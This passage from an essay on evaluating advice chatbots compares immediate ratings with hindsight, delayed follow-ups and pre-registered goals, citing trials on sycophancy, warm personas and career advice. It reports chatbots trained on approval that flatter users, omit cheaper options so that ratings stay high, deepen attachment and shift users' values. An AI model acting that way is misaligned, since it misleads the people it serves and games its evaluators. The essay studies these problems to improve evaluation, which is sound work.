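| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of returning the product | 64% | 23% |

A study that used only the first row would have reported a tie. On the second rating, the two versions differed by more than a point, in the same direction as the true value.

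How well the first rating predicted the true value also depended on the training. The rating and the true value correlated significantly for the hindsight version (p = 0.0005) but not for the other (p = 0.47). If the test counted each participant once, those p-values correspond to correlations of roughly 0.34 and 0.07. So an immediate rating was somewhat informative for the chatbot that mostly told the truth, but almost uninformative for the one trained to please people on the spot. Wen and colleagues' judges likewise made more mistakes after a model had trained on approval.

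### How far a simulated future can stand in for a real one

The shop is close to an ideal case because the target is known and it is easy to look up whether a television has 8K resolution. The human participants also saw the true outcome rather than a model's guess, so their ratings are better evidence for hindsight in general than for simulation.

The evidence for simulation comes from experiments with simulated customers. When a much smaller and less accurate model predicted the outcomes, the hindsight version still reached a value of +0.12, compared with +0.18 with the larger model. In each of ten scenarios judged by 30 real people, the simulated customer agreed with the majority about which shop was better. That is encouraging, but ten out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate of around 70%.

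Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator can help, but their argument applies to lying, not to bad advice given honestly. A simulator that overestimates how often new restaurants succeed would reward a chatbot for encouraging people to open one, even if the chatbot described the plan truthfully. Training would push the chatbot toward recommending choices that the simulator overrates, just as training on human ratings pushes it toward phrases that raters overrate.

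Hindsight also reveals only what happened, but the customer may need to know what would have happened with a different choice. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, and the chatbot trained on hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and got the promised racks. A rating after delivery would be high, because the customer has no way to learn that they could have saved $180. In one version of the simulation, customers learned about all the options, which would solve this problem, but real customers seldom get that information.

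The other limit is how far ahead the simulation has to look. The paper bounds the error from stopping early. Suppose benefits arrive in steps and a person values each step at γ times the one before, with γ below 1. If the evaluator sees the outcome up to step N, then

largest possible error = γ^(N+1) × largest possible difference in lifetime benefit

With weekly steps and γ = 0.9, the error drops below 5% of the maximum after 28 weeks. With γ = 0.99, which is closer to how people think about a career or a marriage, it takes 298 weeks, or nearly six years. By contrast, a customer who buys a television learns the outcome when they unpack it. Most of a simulator's prediction of six years of someone's life would be guesswork, and the researchers acknowledge that a simple query to a model may not be enough for long-term outcomes.

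### Asking people weeks later

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed any advice and how they were doing.

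Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they followed the advice. On a five-point scale, they rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher than those who did not follow it. Their general well-being also improved more. Without a control group, these results would make the product look successful.

But 59.5% of the hobby group had also followed advice, and they too rated its effect about one point higher than non-followers did. Their advantage in well-being over non-followers was, if anything, slightly larger than in the group that had discussed a problem. Overall, well-being at the follow-up did not differ between the two groups. People who follow advice may just be more likely to improve anyway, or to report good outcomes to researchers.

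Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. An immediate measure of mood would therefore have ranked the hobby conversation higher. A delayed check can correct initial ratings of a system that were too low as well as those that were too high.

None of this measures whether the advice was right. Someone who sees a doctor about a lump because a chatbot suggested it has followed good advice but may feel no happier three weeks later. The participants also reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, and the researchers did not verify their reports.

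Trials with repeated conversations show how users' ratings change over time. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one model by adjusting its internal activity. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and encouraging users to form a relationship with the model. About 2,000 people each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

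| | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session (0 to 100) | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful, average over the month | No significant difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended, average over the month | 6 points higher |

A company that chose a personality based on first impressions would have overestimated that personality's lasting appeal almost threefold. Helpfulness ratings hardly changed over the month, so some early ratings hold up better than others. People grew more attached to the warm versions while enjoying them less, and four weeks of use did not detectably improve their psychological or social health.

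In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people consistently found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one across sessions, felt better after using it and were readier to act on its advice. Over the same weeks they reported less satisfaction with their dealings with other people (5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70), which no rating of the chatbot would have revealed. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory.

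*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Google DeepMind, gave 992 people relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, one had a profile from a questionnaire, and one had no information about the person. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. A study of the memory version alone could not have separated the effect of memory from that of repeated use.

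### Cost, drop-out and luck

Two objections to delayed checks are their expense and the time they take. Akbulut and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour plus a $4 bonus. Based on the average length of the sessions and the intake questionnaire, that comes to about $56 a person, or $55,000 for all participants. An AI company can easily afford that, but few university laboratories can do it often. Time is the harder constraint for companies. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, so the results of a check after three months would often apply to a version that had already been replaced.

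A developer could run delayed checks on a small sample and rely on immediate ratings in between. But training on those ratings is likely to change how well they predict the later result, as the shop experiment shows. The developer would therefore have to keep repeating the checks.

Some participants also disappear before the follow-up.

| Trial | Length | Share who completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | About 95% |
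| Kirk and colleagues | 21 sessions over four weeks | 89% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, chatbot groups | 12 sessions over three weeks | 84% |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five consecutive days | Excluded anyone who missed a day |

Follow-up surveys can overstate satisfaction if people with bad outcomes drop out more often. Suppose 60% of users are happy with how things turned out, and 95% of the happy users answer the follow-up but only 75% of the others do. Even with a response rate of 87%, the researcher would find that 66% of respondents are happy. When very few people drop out, researchers can put a useful limit on the possible error. If everyone missing from the personal-advice trial had ignored the advice, the share who followed it would fall from 75.6% to about 72%. Researchers can't do the same for ratings on a live product, because almost everyone is missing.

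Luck is a separate problem, because good advice sometimes ends badly. If one assistant's advice works out 70% of the time and another's 60%, a researcher needs about 350 people per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Luck adds noise rather than bias, so larger samples reduce the problem, but only when each person's luck is independent. If a thousand people buy the same share on an assistant's advice, their results count as one observation. In such cases it is better to judge whether the decision was sound given what anyone could have known at the time, which requires an expert or a record of past results.

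### Rationalising, and values that have changed

People also defend their choices. Someone who left a job on a chatbot's advice has a motive to think leaving was a good idea, so a researcher who asks a month later may hear a justification rather than how things turned out. Many of the Claude users who acted on false beliefs expressed no regret, though they may not have found out that the beliefs were false.

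A comparison group deals with part of this problem, as long as both groups defend their decisions to about the same extent. It also removes the effects of the season, the economy and any recovery people would have made anyway, since they tend to seek advice at a low point. The comparison fails if one system makes people surer of themselves than the other does. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots that endorsed the user's side had this effect, so a delayed rating could still favour the sycophantic system.

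Before receiving advice, each person writes down what they want from the decision and how much each goal matters. The researcher later scores the outcome against that list, using facts such as salary or hours where possible. Because the list is written in advance, the person cannot drop unmet goals from the evaluation. The list will leave out anything the person didn't think of, so the follow-up should also include an open question about surprises.

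The advance record matters most when the system has changed what the person wants. Suppose a woman looking for work cares mainly about free evenings. After a month of conversations with a career assistant, she cares mainly about salary and takes a well-paid job with long hours. The table shows illustrative scores out of 10 for two jobs, based on her values before and after those conversations.

| | Free evenings | Salary | Score by her earlier values (80% evenings, 20% salary) | Score by her later values (30% evenings, 70% salary) |
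|---|---|---|---|---|
| The job she took | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| The job she turned down | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 5.2 |

She feels no regret later and will tell researchers that the assistant served her well. Her regret in the technical sense, measured by her earlier values, is 3.8 points. Delaying the rating further would not make it more informative about those values, because she no longer judges by them.

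*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues in which something like this may have happened. Students, and later a national online sample, spent four days reflecting on their careers, either by talking with GPT-4o or by writing in a journal. Both groups answered daily questions for four days beforehand and answered again a month afterward. Those who talked to the AI ended up less committed to their career plans than those who wrote. Because the researchers assigned the methods at random, they can attribute the difference to the method rather than to the ordinary doubts of people thinking about their future.

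They cannot tell from it whether the change was good. The conversations may have undermined sound plans or revealed flaws in weak ones, and asking the participants would not settle the question, because the conversations had already changed the standards they would judge by. The drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found is uncertain in the same way. People spent as much time with others as before and did not feel significantly less understood by them, so their expectations may have risen while their friends stayed the same.

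The woman's earlier values are not necessarily the right ones. She may have learned during that month that she could not pay her rent on the lower salary, which would make her new priorities an improvement. A researcher can at least check what the assistant told her, to separate changes based on true claims from changes based on false ones. If the claims were true and her priorities still changed, the researcher can report the score under both her earlier and her new values.
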